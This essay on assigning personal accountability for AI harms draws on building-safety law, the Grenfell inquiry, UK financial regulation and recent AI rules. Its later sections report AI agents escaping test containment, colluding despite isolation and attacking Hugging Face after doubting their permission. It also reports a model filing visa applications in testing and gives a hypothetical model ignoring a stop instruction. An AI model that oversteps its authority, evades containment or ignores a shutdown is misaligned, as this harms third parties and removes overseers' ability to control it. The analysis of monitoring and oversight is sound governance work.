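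The law also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that breaks these rules can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

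Most incidents covered by SB 53 involve an actual death, injury or catastrophe, although one category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls. The English duty to report a dangerous drawing applies much earlier. A similar rule for AI would cover a test environment with an open internet connection, even if no agent had yet escaped through it.

Singer and colleagues explain that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence for future policy, since governments risk acting too early on poor information or too late to prevent harm. They add that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The law generates evidence reasonably well without identifying who made each decision, but it is less useful for personal accountability because a release report does not have to name the person who approved the model.

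### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). Later commitments list xAI under SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check them again, and have an independent committee of its board oversee everything.

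The Accord had no deadlines until December, when the White House published a timetable. By 31 December 2026 each company is due to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

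The Accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Its main value for accountability may be the records it produces. If auditors report a weakness to a board committee, the directors will struggle to deny later that they knew about it. The executives also signed by name, which is more personal than a building client's corporate signature, but they signed a general promise, not an approval of any particular model.

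In October the White House's AI task force also told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A State Department spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, that the trigger was an Anthropic model that submitted visa applications during testing. A building client knows in advance which dangers its project team must report, and AI developers need an equally clear definition of what to report.

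### Why a building gateway would not fit an AI release

The Anthropic model and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were both still in testing, so an approval point at public release would have come too late. The first AI gateway would have to come before a developer gives a powerful model internet access or lets its own staff rely on it.

Developers also seldom release a model to everyone at once. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic first limited its Mythos model to a small group of partners, including banks and large technology companies, and then added another 150 organisations. The partial completion certificate is a good precedent for requiring a separate decision for each wider release. A developer could also sort later changes by risk, as builders do. It might simply record a correction to the model's help page, notify a regulator when it retrained the model to refuse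 fewer medical questions, and seek approval before letting the model run programs on customers' computers.

The hardest problem is deciding what an AI regulator would check. At gateway two, the building regulator compares a design with the building regulations, but frontier AI has no agreed test of compliance. An AI regulator could check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, but a developer with a vague framework would then pass easily.

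Approval could also take too long. A 20-week wait is expensive for a tower that may stand for a century, but a frontier model could become outdated in that time. For most releases, requiring a record would be more practical than requiring approval, at least until better tests exist. The case for prior approval is strongest for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall them.

### A release record

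An AI law could require the developer to complete a record before each significant release, including the start of internal use. Much of the record's design can come from the building log, but it should also name the person who decides on the release and include space for unsolicited objections.

| Entry | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Decision | The exact version of the model, who will have access, what tools it can use, and any conditions |
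| Evidence | The test results and reports that the approver read, with their dates and known gaps |
| Advice and dissent | The name and job of each adviser, a summary of their advice, and any objection in the objector's own words |
| Approval | The approver's name, position and signature, the date, and the reasons for overruling any objection |
| Later changes | Each significant alteration, who approved it, and whether the earlier tests still apply |

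Suppose a developer wants to let a new model browse the web and make purchases for customers. In 3 of 500 trials, the model continues after a tester tells it to stop. The head of testing asks for another two weeks to find the cause. The head of research approves the release anyway, because a competitor has just launched a similar product.

If the model later empties a customer's bank account, the record will show that the head of research knew about the failures and why the launch went ahead. It will also protect the head of testing, whose warning might otherwise survive only in a private message. If the head of research had a good reason, for example that all three failures came from a fault in the test software, the record would help them defend the decision.

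The developer should send a copy of the record to its outside auditor or a regulator on the day of the decision, so that nobody can secretly rewrite it after an accident. The public version could leave out the names of junior staff and details that would help an attacker. Knowingly making a false entry should be an offence, just as it is an offence to mislead the Building Safety Regulator.

People may write less frankly if they expect a prosecutor to read the record, or they may move the real discussion to a phone call. The English reporting rule suggests a partial solution. The law could bar prosecutors from using an objection against the person who made it, unless that person lied, while still letting them use the approver's own entry as evidence. It should also require the approver to have the power to stop the release.

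## Named senior managers in finance, where the rules already cover AI

A prosecutor who wants to charge an officer of a building company must first show that the officer had real power over the company's policy. British financial law largely settles that question in advance. A regulator approves a bank's senior managers before they start work and receives a written statement of what each is responsible for. If something goes wrong in a manager's area, the regulator can fine that manager for doing too little to prevent it.

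These rules form the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. They already apply when these firms use AI.

### How the regime works

Parliament created the regime after the 2008 financial crisis, and two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets.

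Certain jobs, such as chief executive, head of risk or head of operations, count as senior management functions. A firm must check that its candidate for one of these jobs is fit and proper, then get a regulator's approval. It must also submit a statement of responsibilities, which describes what the manager will answer for, and keep it up to date.

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a regulator can take action against a senior manager on two grounds. The first is failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the firm from breaking a rule in the manager's area. The second is breaking the conduct rules that apply to the manager personally, which also require reasonable steps to control the area effectively and keep it within the law.

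When an insurer rejects hundreds of valid claims, the senior manager in charge of claims is liable only if the regulator proves, on the balance of probabilities, that the insurer broke a rule, that claims were this manager's responsibility, and that the manager did less than someone in that job reasonably should have done. Parliament legislated in 2013 to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but moved the burden of proof to the regulator in 2016. A manager can challenge the regulator's decision at an independent tribunal.

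The usual sanction is a fine or a ban, and neither requires a criminal conviction. A senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail can also be convicted of a crime and imprisoned for up to seven years, but only if the manager knew of the risk and behaved far below the expected standard.

Some less senior staff, such as traders and mortgage advisers, could also do significant harm. No regulator approves them, but their employer must assess them every year and certify that they are fit for the job. Basic conduct rules, including duties to act with integrity and due care, apply to nearly everyone at the firm, but not to support staff such as cleaners and receptionists. The firm must train its staff in these rules and tell the regulator when it disciplines someone for breaking them.

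### The failed computer migration at TSB

In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers (*Final Notice*, 2023). His case is the nearest precedent for penalising a senior manager over an AI failure.

TSB used the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid in 2015, TSB decided to move to a new system that Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, and TSB had no direct contracts with them for this work. Abarca had previously run SABIS's Spanish company. His statement of responsibilities put him in charge of TSB's technology and the migration, and he was also responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS.

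TSB had warnings. It moved a few services early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and had problems with each of them. In October 2017 the chief risk officer told the board that the bank still could not understand the risks in SABIS's services, including those from its suppliers.

On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident of being ready, although some tests were unfinished. Three of its four most important suppliers had confirmed that they were ready, and the fourth did so five days later, but nearly all of these confirmations depended on work still to be done. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter. On 17 April he assured the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was prepared and that he was satisfied with its confirmation. The board had a 972-page memorandum on the migration, but its papers did not include the letter from SABIS.

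TSB moved its customers to the new system that weekend and had no practical way to go back. The data arrived safely, but online, telephone and branch banking failed. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took until December to resolve. The bank paid £32.7 million in compensation, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*, and the two regulators fined it £48.65 million.

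The PRA faulted Abarca for not making sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the early problems, for not finding out whether SABIS and its main suppliers were ready or how well SABIS controlled those suppliers, and for relying on SABIS's letter without challenging it. The bank had to supervise the work as well as have proper contracts. The PRA did not find that Abarca had been reckless or dishonest, and it acknowledged that he had helped to postpone an earlier migration date.

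The PRA set the fine at 15% of Abarca's income for the year, or £116,600, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled early. A fine based on income suits an industry with very high salaries. At the same rate, an AI executive earning £10 million a year would pay £1.5 million before any discount.

The case is good evidence that a manager cannot simply accept a supplier's word. It also shows how written responsibilities can help a regulator identify who should have acted in a complicated project. The PRA could identify who should have questioned SABIS, even though TSB had a risk department, internal auditors and outside consultants who produced more than 40 reports. But because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what was reasonable.

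### The enforcement record and the 2026 reforms

Fines like Abarca's are rare. The best-known earlier case was in 2018, when the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The fine was for something Staley did himself, not for failing to prevent a problem in a department.

In April 2022, six years after the regime began, the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers and 16 into other staff, according to *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* by the law firm Macfarlanes. These figures are a poor guide to how many people regulators punish, because an investigation can end without a penalty. Macfarlanes expected more fines within two years. It also thought the Abarca case left open whether a senior manager could be liable for misconduct by more junior staff, because the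 PRA had penalised Abarca for his own assurances to the board.

The government reviewed the regime after a decade. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) supported keeping individual accountability but concluded that several legal requirements created paperwork without improving conduct. The government planned to remove certification from the statute and let the regulators write simpler rules. It would also let firms make some senior appointments by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval, and give regulators more freedom over statements of responsibilities. The government and the regulators wanted to halve the burden of the regime.

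Large firms complained that annual certification required thousands of assessments, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. A minority disagreed, saying that certification gives staff below the top managers a sense of responsibility and that standards could slip without it.

Most of the 58 responses came from financial firms and their trade bodies, which have an interest in lighter rules. The Treasury also did not compare misconduct before and after 2016. Its review is therefore reasonable evidence of the regime's costs but weak evidence of whether it prevents harm. The changes need an Act of Parliament, and in April 2026 the government said only that it would legislate when parliamentary time allowed.

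The review is a reason not to copy the full certification system for AI. If a developer had to certify thousands of engineers every year, the process would probably become a formality there too. Approving a few senior people and writing down their duties is much cheaper.

### Who answers for a bank's AI

The FCA and PRA considered requiring firms to give a senior manager specific responsibility for AI. The feedback was against it, and the regulators confirmed that whoever runs a business area is accountable for the AI used there (Noon, 2026, *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability*). For example, the senior manager for retail lending is accountable for software that turns down loan applications, even if the job description doesn't mention AI.

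Addleshaw Goddard says that technology normally falls under the head of operations, while the chief risk officer oversees risk controls. It doubts that the manager of a business area could escape responsibility by blaming either of them. The regulators' choice is sensible because the manager of a service knows its customers and can usually stop using a faulty tool. The danger is that each of the three managers assumes another has tested it. A firm can avoid this by recording who approves each tool, who monitors it and who can switch it off.

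In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), MPs on the Treasury Committee concluded that the FCA and PRA were not doing enough about the risks of AI. They recommended stress tests for AI and asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how much assurance a senior manager needs before relying on AI. The committee had heard that some managers struggled to judge opaque tools, and that uncertainty about personal liability might be discouraging firms from using AI.

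The MPs also wanted the government to use its powers over "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Once the Treasury designates such a supplier, the financial regulators can oversee its services directly. The Treasury had not designated any AI or cloud company by January 2026, according to SCL's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms* (2026).

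The Treasury and the regulators replied in April. They rejected the committee's charge that they were waiting to see what happened, and said that existing rules already covered AI (Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026)). The TSB case supports them, because the PRA needed no special technology law to fine Abarca. But it also supports the MPs' request for guidance. Abarca could not have used the PRA's account of what he should have done, because the PRA published it five years after the migration.

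In July 2026 the FCA published *The Mills Review* by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. Mills (2026) describes five roles a person can have as AI takes on more of the work, and assesses how well the senior managers' rules work for each.

| Person's role | What the AI does | How well the rules work |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | Well |
| Collaborator | Works alongside the person | Well |
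| Consultant | Recommends, and the person decides | Well, though the person may need to challenge its advice |
| Approver | Prepares actions for the person to authorise | Accountability is clear, but oversight is harder |
| Observer | Acts within limits while the person monitors it | It is difficult to show that the person has meaningful control |

Mills concluded that the regime should stay and that the FCA should clarify what reasonable steps mean for more independent AI. No firm that contributed to the review wanted a different model of accountability. This agreement provides only limited reassurance, because most firms still keep people closely involved and have little experience of the observer role, where the rules are weakest.

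The review did not itself change the rules. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expected the FCA to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026. These would help managers most if they included a tool that acts without needing approval for each decision, because existing cases offer the least guidance there.

### Reasonable steps when the supplier keeps changing the model

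Abarca dealt with one large launch on a known date. A bank that rents an AI model may have to deal with a new version every few weeks, and the supplier may not reveal how any of them works. Mills warns that a single check before launch may miss changes in a model's performance. He recommends continuing to test the model while it is in use, with controls that detect unexpected behaviour.

Suppose a small bank uses an outside company's model to decide applications for personal loans. The manager responsible for lending cannot inspect the model, but can test its decisions. The bank could keep 1,000 past applications for which it knows the right answer, and run each new version of the model on them before using it for real decisions. If the number of wrong refusals rises from 20 to 60, the bank should keep the old version until it understands why.

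The manager should also have staff recheck a random sample of live decisions each week, and should set an error rate at which people take over from the model. The bank needs enough trained staff to do this work. The contract should give the bank notice of changes to the model and access to the old version while it tests the new one.

The findings against Abarca suggest that the manager should also ask the supplier for completed test results instead of a promise of good performance, find out which other companies the supplier depends on, and reconsider the arrangement after any serious mistake. The board should see the evidence as well as the manager's opinion of it.

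It is reasonable to expect a manager to know how often the model makes wrong loan decisions and what happens to the people it refuses. The manager does not need to understand the model's internal workings, and it would be unfair to penalise someone for failing to explain a calculation that even the developer cannot explain.

A small bank may have too little bargaining power to make a large developer give notice of changes to its model. The PRA holds that senior managers cannot outsource their responsibilities, so the developer's refusal would not excuse the manager. The reasonable step may then be to use the model only for work that staff can check, such as drafting letters. If many banks face the same refusal, regulating the developer directly would be better than blaming each bank's manager.

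Addleshaw Goddard describes a more difficult case. A firm introduces an AI tool that tested well and cuts the average wait for a decision from a month to two days. The tool gives 95% of customers the same result as before, but its failures seriously harm the other 5%. The manager knew it might sometimes behave unexpectedly and put safeguards in place, but they were imperfect. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but accepts that the present rules leave room for dispute.

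The decision to introduce the tool could well have been reasonable, but the manager's later behaviour should matter more. If the tool handles 10,000 cases a month, it seriously harms 500 people each month. The manager would have a good defence if they spotted the pattern early, stopped the tool and compensated the customers it had harmed, but not if they let it run for half a year because the average wait looked excellent. The defence would be weaker still if most of the failures affected one group, such as customers with disabilities, and nobody had checked.

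When AI works in Mills's observer role, a person cannot review each action in time, so the most important steps come before the system starts. A manager could limit how much money the system can move, make its transactions reversible for a day, and require a person's approval for unusual ones. If the manager cannot set limits that keep a mistake small, letting the system act alone is probably unreasonable.

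### What would suit a developer and what would suit a deployer

| Part of the finance regime | Nearest part of building control | Main difference | Best use in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator approves senior managers | Company designates an individual for a principal role | The building regulator does not approve the individual | Frontier developers |
| Statement of responsibilities | Written appointments and signed declarations | The finance statement always concerns a named person | Developers and deployers |
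| Duty to take reasonable steps | Officer liability for consent, connivance or neglect | A financial regulator can act without a criminal trial | Deployers now, and developers once they have clearer safety duties |
| Employer certifies staff | Regulator registers inspectors | A financial firm judges its own employees | A few high-risk jobs at large deployers |
| Conduct rules | Code for registered inspectors | The finance rules cover most employees | Developers and deployers |
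| No approval point for a new AI tool | Gateways | A higher-risk building project must stop until the regulator approves it | The developer's riskiest releases |

The finance model suits large deployers best because a hospital or council, like a bank, already has managers who run particular services and must follow rules about them. If a hospital used an AI assistant to rank emergency patients, the director of emergency care could have a written duty to take reasonable steps to keep it safe. A village school that uses a chatbot for homework needs something much simpler. Noon suggests that before an organisation starts using AI, it should ask who will be watching it and whether that person could prove they were doing so, questions a school could answer in a page.

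The finance model is harder to apply to frontier AI developers, because a duty to prevent breaches depends on existing rules. A bank's senior managers work under a large body of financial regulation, while a developer in California mainly has to follow a safety framework that it wrote itself. If that framework is vague, a senior manager could take every reasonable step to follow it and still release a dangerous model. Developers therefore need specific safety duties first, along with the kind of records that building control requires and, for the riskiest releases, its approval points.

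Approving senior managers would still be worthwhile at these companies. A regulator would need to assess perhaps three or four people, such as the chief executive and the heads of research and safety, at each of a handful of developers, whereas a licensing board might have to examine thousands of engineers. Banks need permission to operate in Britain, but AI developers usually do not, so to make approval enforceable, the law would have to bar them from releasing a frontier model without approved managers in place.

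Some financial firms told the Treasury that personal accountability discourages candidates from abroad, particularly Americans. An AI developer could make the same complaint and might keep its senior decision-makers outside Britain. As with licensed engineers, the law could apply to any frontier model offered in Britain. The approved manager would need the authority to withhold the model from British customers.

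The finance regime covers only regulated firms, so deployers and developers would need separate named managers. The PRA could fine TSB's chief information officer, but a bank's regulators have no similar power over the head of research at an AI company whose update causes the bank to refuse good customers. A law covering both companies should require the developer's manager to tell the bank about significant changes and share the relevant test results. The bank's manager would then be responsible for testing the new version on the bank's customers and deciding whether to use it.

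## Finding who is responsible when many people contributed

The Prudential Regulation Authority could identify who should have questioned TSB's supplier because the bank had written down its chief information officer's duties before the migration. Without a document like that, an investigator has to start from the harm and work back through everyone who contributed to it.

So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Thompson would judge each official individually, because blaming whoever is at the top ignores how much their subordinates decide for themselves, and blaming the whole organisation lets each member avoid answering personally. In his view,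 an official is responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion, even if somebody else would have done the same.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, partly because of faulty software. Programmers, managers, safety testers and hospital staff all played some part. Nissenbaum described three further obstacles to accountability: programmers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame "the computer", and companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it.

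Causal contribution, fault and role responsibility are different things, and people often confuse them when arguing about blame. Suppose a hospital pharmacy technician carelessly types too high a dose on a bottle's label, and a nurse gives a patient that dose. Both helped to cause the overdose. The technician was at fault for being careless, but the nurse was not at fault for trusting the label. The chief pharmacist may never have seen the bottle, but has what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called role responsibility, because the chief pharmacist's job is to run a system that catches typing mistakes.

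Lawmakers can assign roles before an accident, but they can do little about causal contribution, which is a matter of fact, and fault often becomes clear only afterwards. When roles have been assigned, an investigator can begin by asking whether, for example, the chief pharmacist did the job properly, which is much easier than comparing the carelessness of 20 people.

### What the Inquiry found at Grenfell Tower

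When the second phase of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry opened in January 2020, its chief lawyer, Richard Millett, said that every firm closely involved in the refurbishment had tried to shift the blame. Morby (2020), in *Grenfell Tower firms accused of merry-go-round of buck passing*, reported that his "sole exception" was the council's building control department, which accepted that it had failed.

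The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, identified errors by many of those involved, at many points in the project. The client, the tenant management organisation that ran the council's housing, took too little care in choosing its architect, Studio E. A reasonably competent architect would have recognised that the cladding was dangerous and that the insulation behind it was combustible, but Studio E did not. Rydon, the principal contractor, had a casual attitude to fire safety and did not make sure that its subcontractors understood their different responsibilities. Harley, the cladding subcontractor, gave fire safety little thought because it expected others, and ultimately building control, to make sure the design was safe.

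The fire engineering firm, Exova, wrote in a draft strategy that the refurbishment would not make fire more likely to spread up the outside of the building. It promised to confirm this with an analysis in a later version, but never produced one. The council's inspectors then failed to ensure the design complied with the regulations.

Some manufacturers knew things the project team did not. In the foreword to the UK government's official response, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (2025), the deputy prime minister said that some companies had concealed how flammable their cladding and insulation were. The Inquiry found that the government, too, was "well aware" of the danger of combustible cladding but "failed to act on what it knew" (quoted in Dezeen).

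All of these organisations contributed to the disaster, but the Grenfell Tower Inquiry stressed that they were not equally responsible. Most contributed through incompetence, and some through dishonesty and greed. An architect who fails to recognise a dangerous panel is less to blame than a manufacturer that hides its test results, even if either could have prevented the fire by behaving properly.

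The project was weakest on role responsibility. Each of the firms that chose materials for the outside wall thought someone else was responsible for checking that the materials were safe. More care from any one of them might have been enough, but the project gave none of them a clear reason to think the check was their job.

### The police files

The law barred the Inquiry from deciding who was criminally responsible, so that question passed to the police and prosecutors. On 30 September 2026 the Metropolitan Police said it had sent its full case files to the Crown Prosecution Service, according to The Star's *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026).

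Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026) reports that the files cover 54 people and 20 companies and organisations, including the housing ministry and the Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea. The possible offences include corporate manslaughter, which only an organisation can commit, and gross negligence manslaughter, the equivalent charge for a person. Prosecutors will also consider health and safety offences, fraud and misconduct in public office. They have promised to decide before the tenth anniversary of the fire on 14 June 2027, according to Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people to prosecutors*.

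The number of files shows that detectives can identify individuals in a project with dozens of firms, although the number of defendants may differ because prosecutors still have to test the evidence against each person. The detectives needed more than nine years to do this. A frontier AI developer may replace its models several times a year, so an investigation of that length would come far too late to influence how it tests its next model.

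### Which gaps the 2022 duties would have closed

Grenfell Tower had 24 storeys, so a similar refurbishment today would come under the rules for higher-risk buildings. This table compares the main failures with those rules.

| Failure in the refurbishment | What the present rules would add | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The client chose its architect without enough care | The client must check the firm's competence and record how it did so | No competence test for the client |
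| Each firm relied on somebody else to check the wall | A principal designer must coordinate the design | A company can hold the role, and no senior person has to sign for it before work starts |
| The fire engineering firm never finished its strategy | The client must show the regulator how the design complies before work starts | No requirement to submit a fire safety strategy |
| The council inspected its own project | The Building Safety Regulator does the inspection | Councils can still inspect their own lower buildings |
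| Manufacturers hid what they knew | Little, because a maker of standard panels is probably not a designer | Ministers are still preparing new laws on construction products |

The outside regulator is probably the most valuable addition. At Grenfell Tower, Harley could assume that building control would catch a mistake, but it did not. Today the client could not start work until the regulator had examined the plans for the outside wall.

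The duties would have done less to prevent mistakes made out of ignorance. Studio E did not know that the panels were dangerous, so it could have signed a false declaration about the design in good faith. The regulator's specialists might have spotted the problem, but they would have relied partly on test results that manufacturers were hiding. Assigning people a role obliges them to find out about such dangers but does not give them the expertise or information to do so. The client's duty to check competence therefore matters as much as the designer's duty to coordinate.

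The rules still have a gap on fire strategies. The Inquiry recommended that a registered fire engineer write a fire strategy for every higher-risk project, and that the client submit it at gateway two and again at gateway three. The UK government replied in 2025 that applicants already had to provide one, but admitted in its *Progress report September 2026* (2026) that this was incorrect. Fire engineering is not yet a regulated profession, although the government has set up a board to advise on regulating it.

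### A director's personal undertaking

The Inquiry also recommended that, at gateway two, a senior manager of the principal designer state that the firm had taken all reasonable steps to ensure that the design was safe. At the same stage, a director or senior manager of the principal contractor would personally undertake to take "all reasonable care" that the finished building was as safe as the regulations required. The contractor would also need a licence.

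The government accepted both recommendations in full in February 2025. It promised to make the designer's statement a legal requirement. It also promised a review and a licensing scheme for contractors, but its list of actions did not include the personal undertaking.

Neither recommendation had become law by September 2026. The UK government was then considering "a range of options" for making senior people more accountable, and emphasised that any change had to be proportionate. It will treat the recommendation on designers as complete once it has held a public consultation and explained its intention to the construction and insurance industries, which could happen before any senior manager has to sign anything.

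A personal undertaking would correct a weakness in the present declarations, which a junior employee can sign for the company. A director who has to sign before construction begins would also have a reason to ask about the fire barriers while there is still time to change the drawings.

The legal effect is harder to predict, because the Inquiry's recommendation does not include a penalty for breaking the undertaking. The undertaking would probably work mainly as evidence. A director who had personally promised to take care would find it difficult to argue that fire safety was someone else's job, and a prosecutor could use the document to help prove neglect. A director of a large contractor might sign one for every tower without reading the file. Some banks came to treat annual staff certificates the same way. Limiting the undertaking to higher-risk buildings, as the Inquiry proposed, makes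 that less likely.

### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

People chose the cladding at Grenfell Tower, but when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no employee had chosen the target or knew that the attack was under way.

The agents were taking part in an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI disclosed soon afterwards that it had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks in order to measure what they could do. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main cause was a highly capable research model that the company used only internally.

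METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had managed to communicate with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days, and the larger group exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Some agents questioned whether they had permission, and ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that one described the plan as "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued.

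People made the decisions that put the agents in a position to attack, so holding only the agents responsible would be a modern form of blaming the computer. OpenAI's accounts mostly describe what the agents did and include little of the employees' reasoning, so this table assigns each decision to the role that would normally make it.

| Human decision | Likely role | What that person could have known | What they could have stopped |
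|---|---|---|---|
| Test an unreleased model with weaker refusals | Head of research | The model was unusually capable and less likely to refuse | The test, until its containment was strong enough for that model |
| Rely on the test environment to contain the agents | Head of security | Whether anyone independent had tried to break out of it | The use of that environment |
| Run the agents without effective live monitoring | Head of monitoring | The company had a review system that could flag dangerous actions | Any run without a working monitor |
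| Decide how to respond to earlier warnings | Head of safety | Models had already broken out of test environments | Similar tests across the company |
| Restart the evaluation | Whoever approved the restart | What had gone wrong before, and whether anyone had fixed it | The run that led to the attack |

Several of these people could have prevented the attack without understanding why the agents behaved as they did. For example, a head of security does not need to know why a model might leave a test environment to check whether it can.

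### What the people in charge could have known

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments. The two failures point to different people. If nobody noticed a warning, the monitoring was probably at fault, and the person responsible for it should explain why the warning was missed. If somebody noticed it and the tests continued, an investigator needs to know who received the report and who had the power to stop the tests.

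Identifying who approved the restart therefore matters most, because it was a deliberate choice made shortly before the harm. The published accounts do not establish which warnings had reached that person. If they had read about the earlier escapes, they had a strong reason to wait, but if the reports had stayed with a junior security team, the fault may lie more with whoever designed the reporting system. A signed record of the decision, with the evidence and any objections attached, would have settled this quickly.

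Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Staff at a company that tests hacking skills expect strange behaviour and may see dozens of odd results in an ordinary week. A fair judgement would depend on what the approver knew on the day of the restart, and on how these warnings compared with the ones that turned out to be harmless.

The evidence on monitoring is less favourable to OpenAI. CyberScoop reported that after the attack, the company ran its automatic review system on records of the agents' work and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the ordinary ChatGPT product's instructions and controls.

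The hundredfold figure is reassuring for people who use ChatGPT, but it is little help in judging the safety of tests that deliberately remove those protections. The result for the review system is good evidence that a practical precaution was available, but the precaution might not have stopped the attack, because somebody would still have had to see the alerts, take them seriously and shut the test down. With 1,200 agents at work, no employee could have read the messages as they arrived, so the company needed an automatic way to pause the test as well as a person with the authority to keep it paused.

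### Who gets to investigate

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of the attack between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI later gave METR more data, and the resulting 91-page analysis is much more informative about the agents than OpenAI's own 37-page report. Although reviewing one week in July was a good way to learn how the agents collaborated, it was a poor way to learn who had decided to continue testing, because warning signs had appeared weeks before the attack.

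A company should not decide which period an investigation into it covers. After the Grenfell Tower fire, a public inquiry could examine decisions over many years and hear from the people who had made them. An AI regulator would need similar powers, including the power to interview employees and obtain internal messages.

State governments have begun to use their existing powers. In August 2026, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

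Whether the attack was foreseeable will depend heavily on the earlier escapes, so they matter as much to California's case as to any judgement about the restart. California is suing the company, so a win would not in itself make any individual liable. The suit could still help identify a responsible individual, because the state's lawyers can demand documents that OpenAI has not published.

### When an AI system writes the code

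In the problem of many hands, a person made the faulty choice, even if it is hard to discover who. That may no longer be true of software, because engineers increasingly ask AI agents to write the code and check only part of it themselves.

Suppose a supplier uses an AI agent to rewrite a council's housing benefit system. Over a weekend the agent produces 40,000 lines of code, and one of them cancels payments to tenants who have changed their surname. An engineer who reads carefully can check about 400 lines an hour, so a full review would take 100 hours, but the delivery manager allows five. The engineer approves the code, and 300 tenants miss their rent payments.

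No person chose to write the faulty line, and the engineer had no realistic chance of finding it by reading. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible in cases like this, where people can neither predict nor control a learning machine's behaviour.

The argument is too pessimistic here. The supplier could not have predicted this particular mistake, but it could easily have predicted that 40,000 lines of unread code would contain some mistakes. It could also have run the old and new systems on last year's claims and compared the payments. That test would have revealed the missing money even if nobody understood why the agent wrote the line.

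Under English building law, a contractor must ensure that its work complies, whichever of its workers does the job. On the same principle, the supplier should answer for code from an AI agent as it would for code from an employee. Inside the company, the key role belongs to whoever decides how much AI-written code can go live and after which tests. In this example, the delivery manager had that role, set a limit that made proper review impossible, and did not replace the review with another check.

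Even when the supplier has run every reasonable test, a failure can still surprise everyone. The tenants have then lost money, but perhaps nobody deserves punishment. In 1996 Nissenbaum proposed keeping accountability separate from compensation, and making the producers of some kinds of software strictly liable for the harm it caused. The supplier would then repay the tenants without the council having to find someone at fault.

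### The danger of blaming the nearest person

A system of named duties can also hold the wrong person responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared some human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the person closest to the failure, who may have had little control over it. The operator's reputation suffers, while the reputations of the technology and the company behind it are largely protected. Elish's cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to deal with a confusing situation at short notice.

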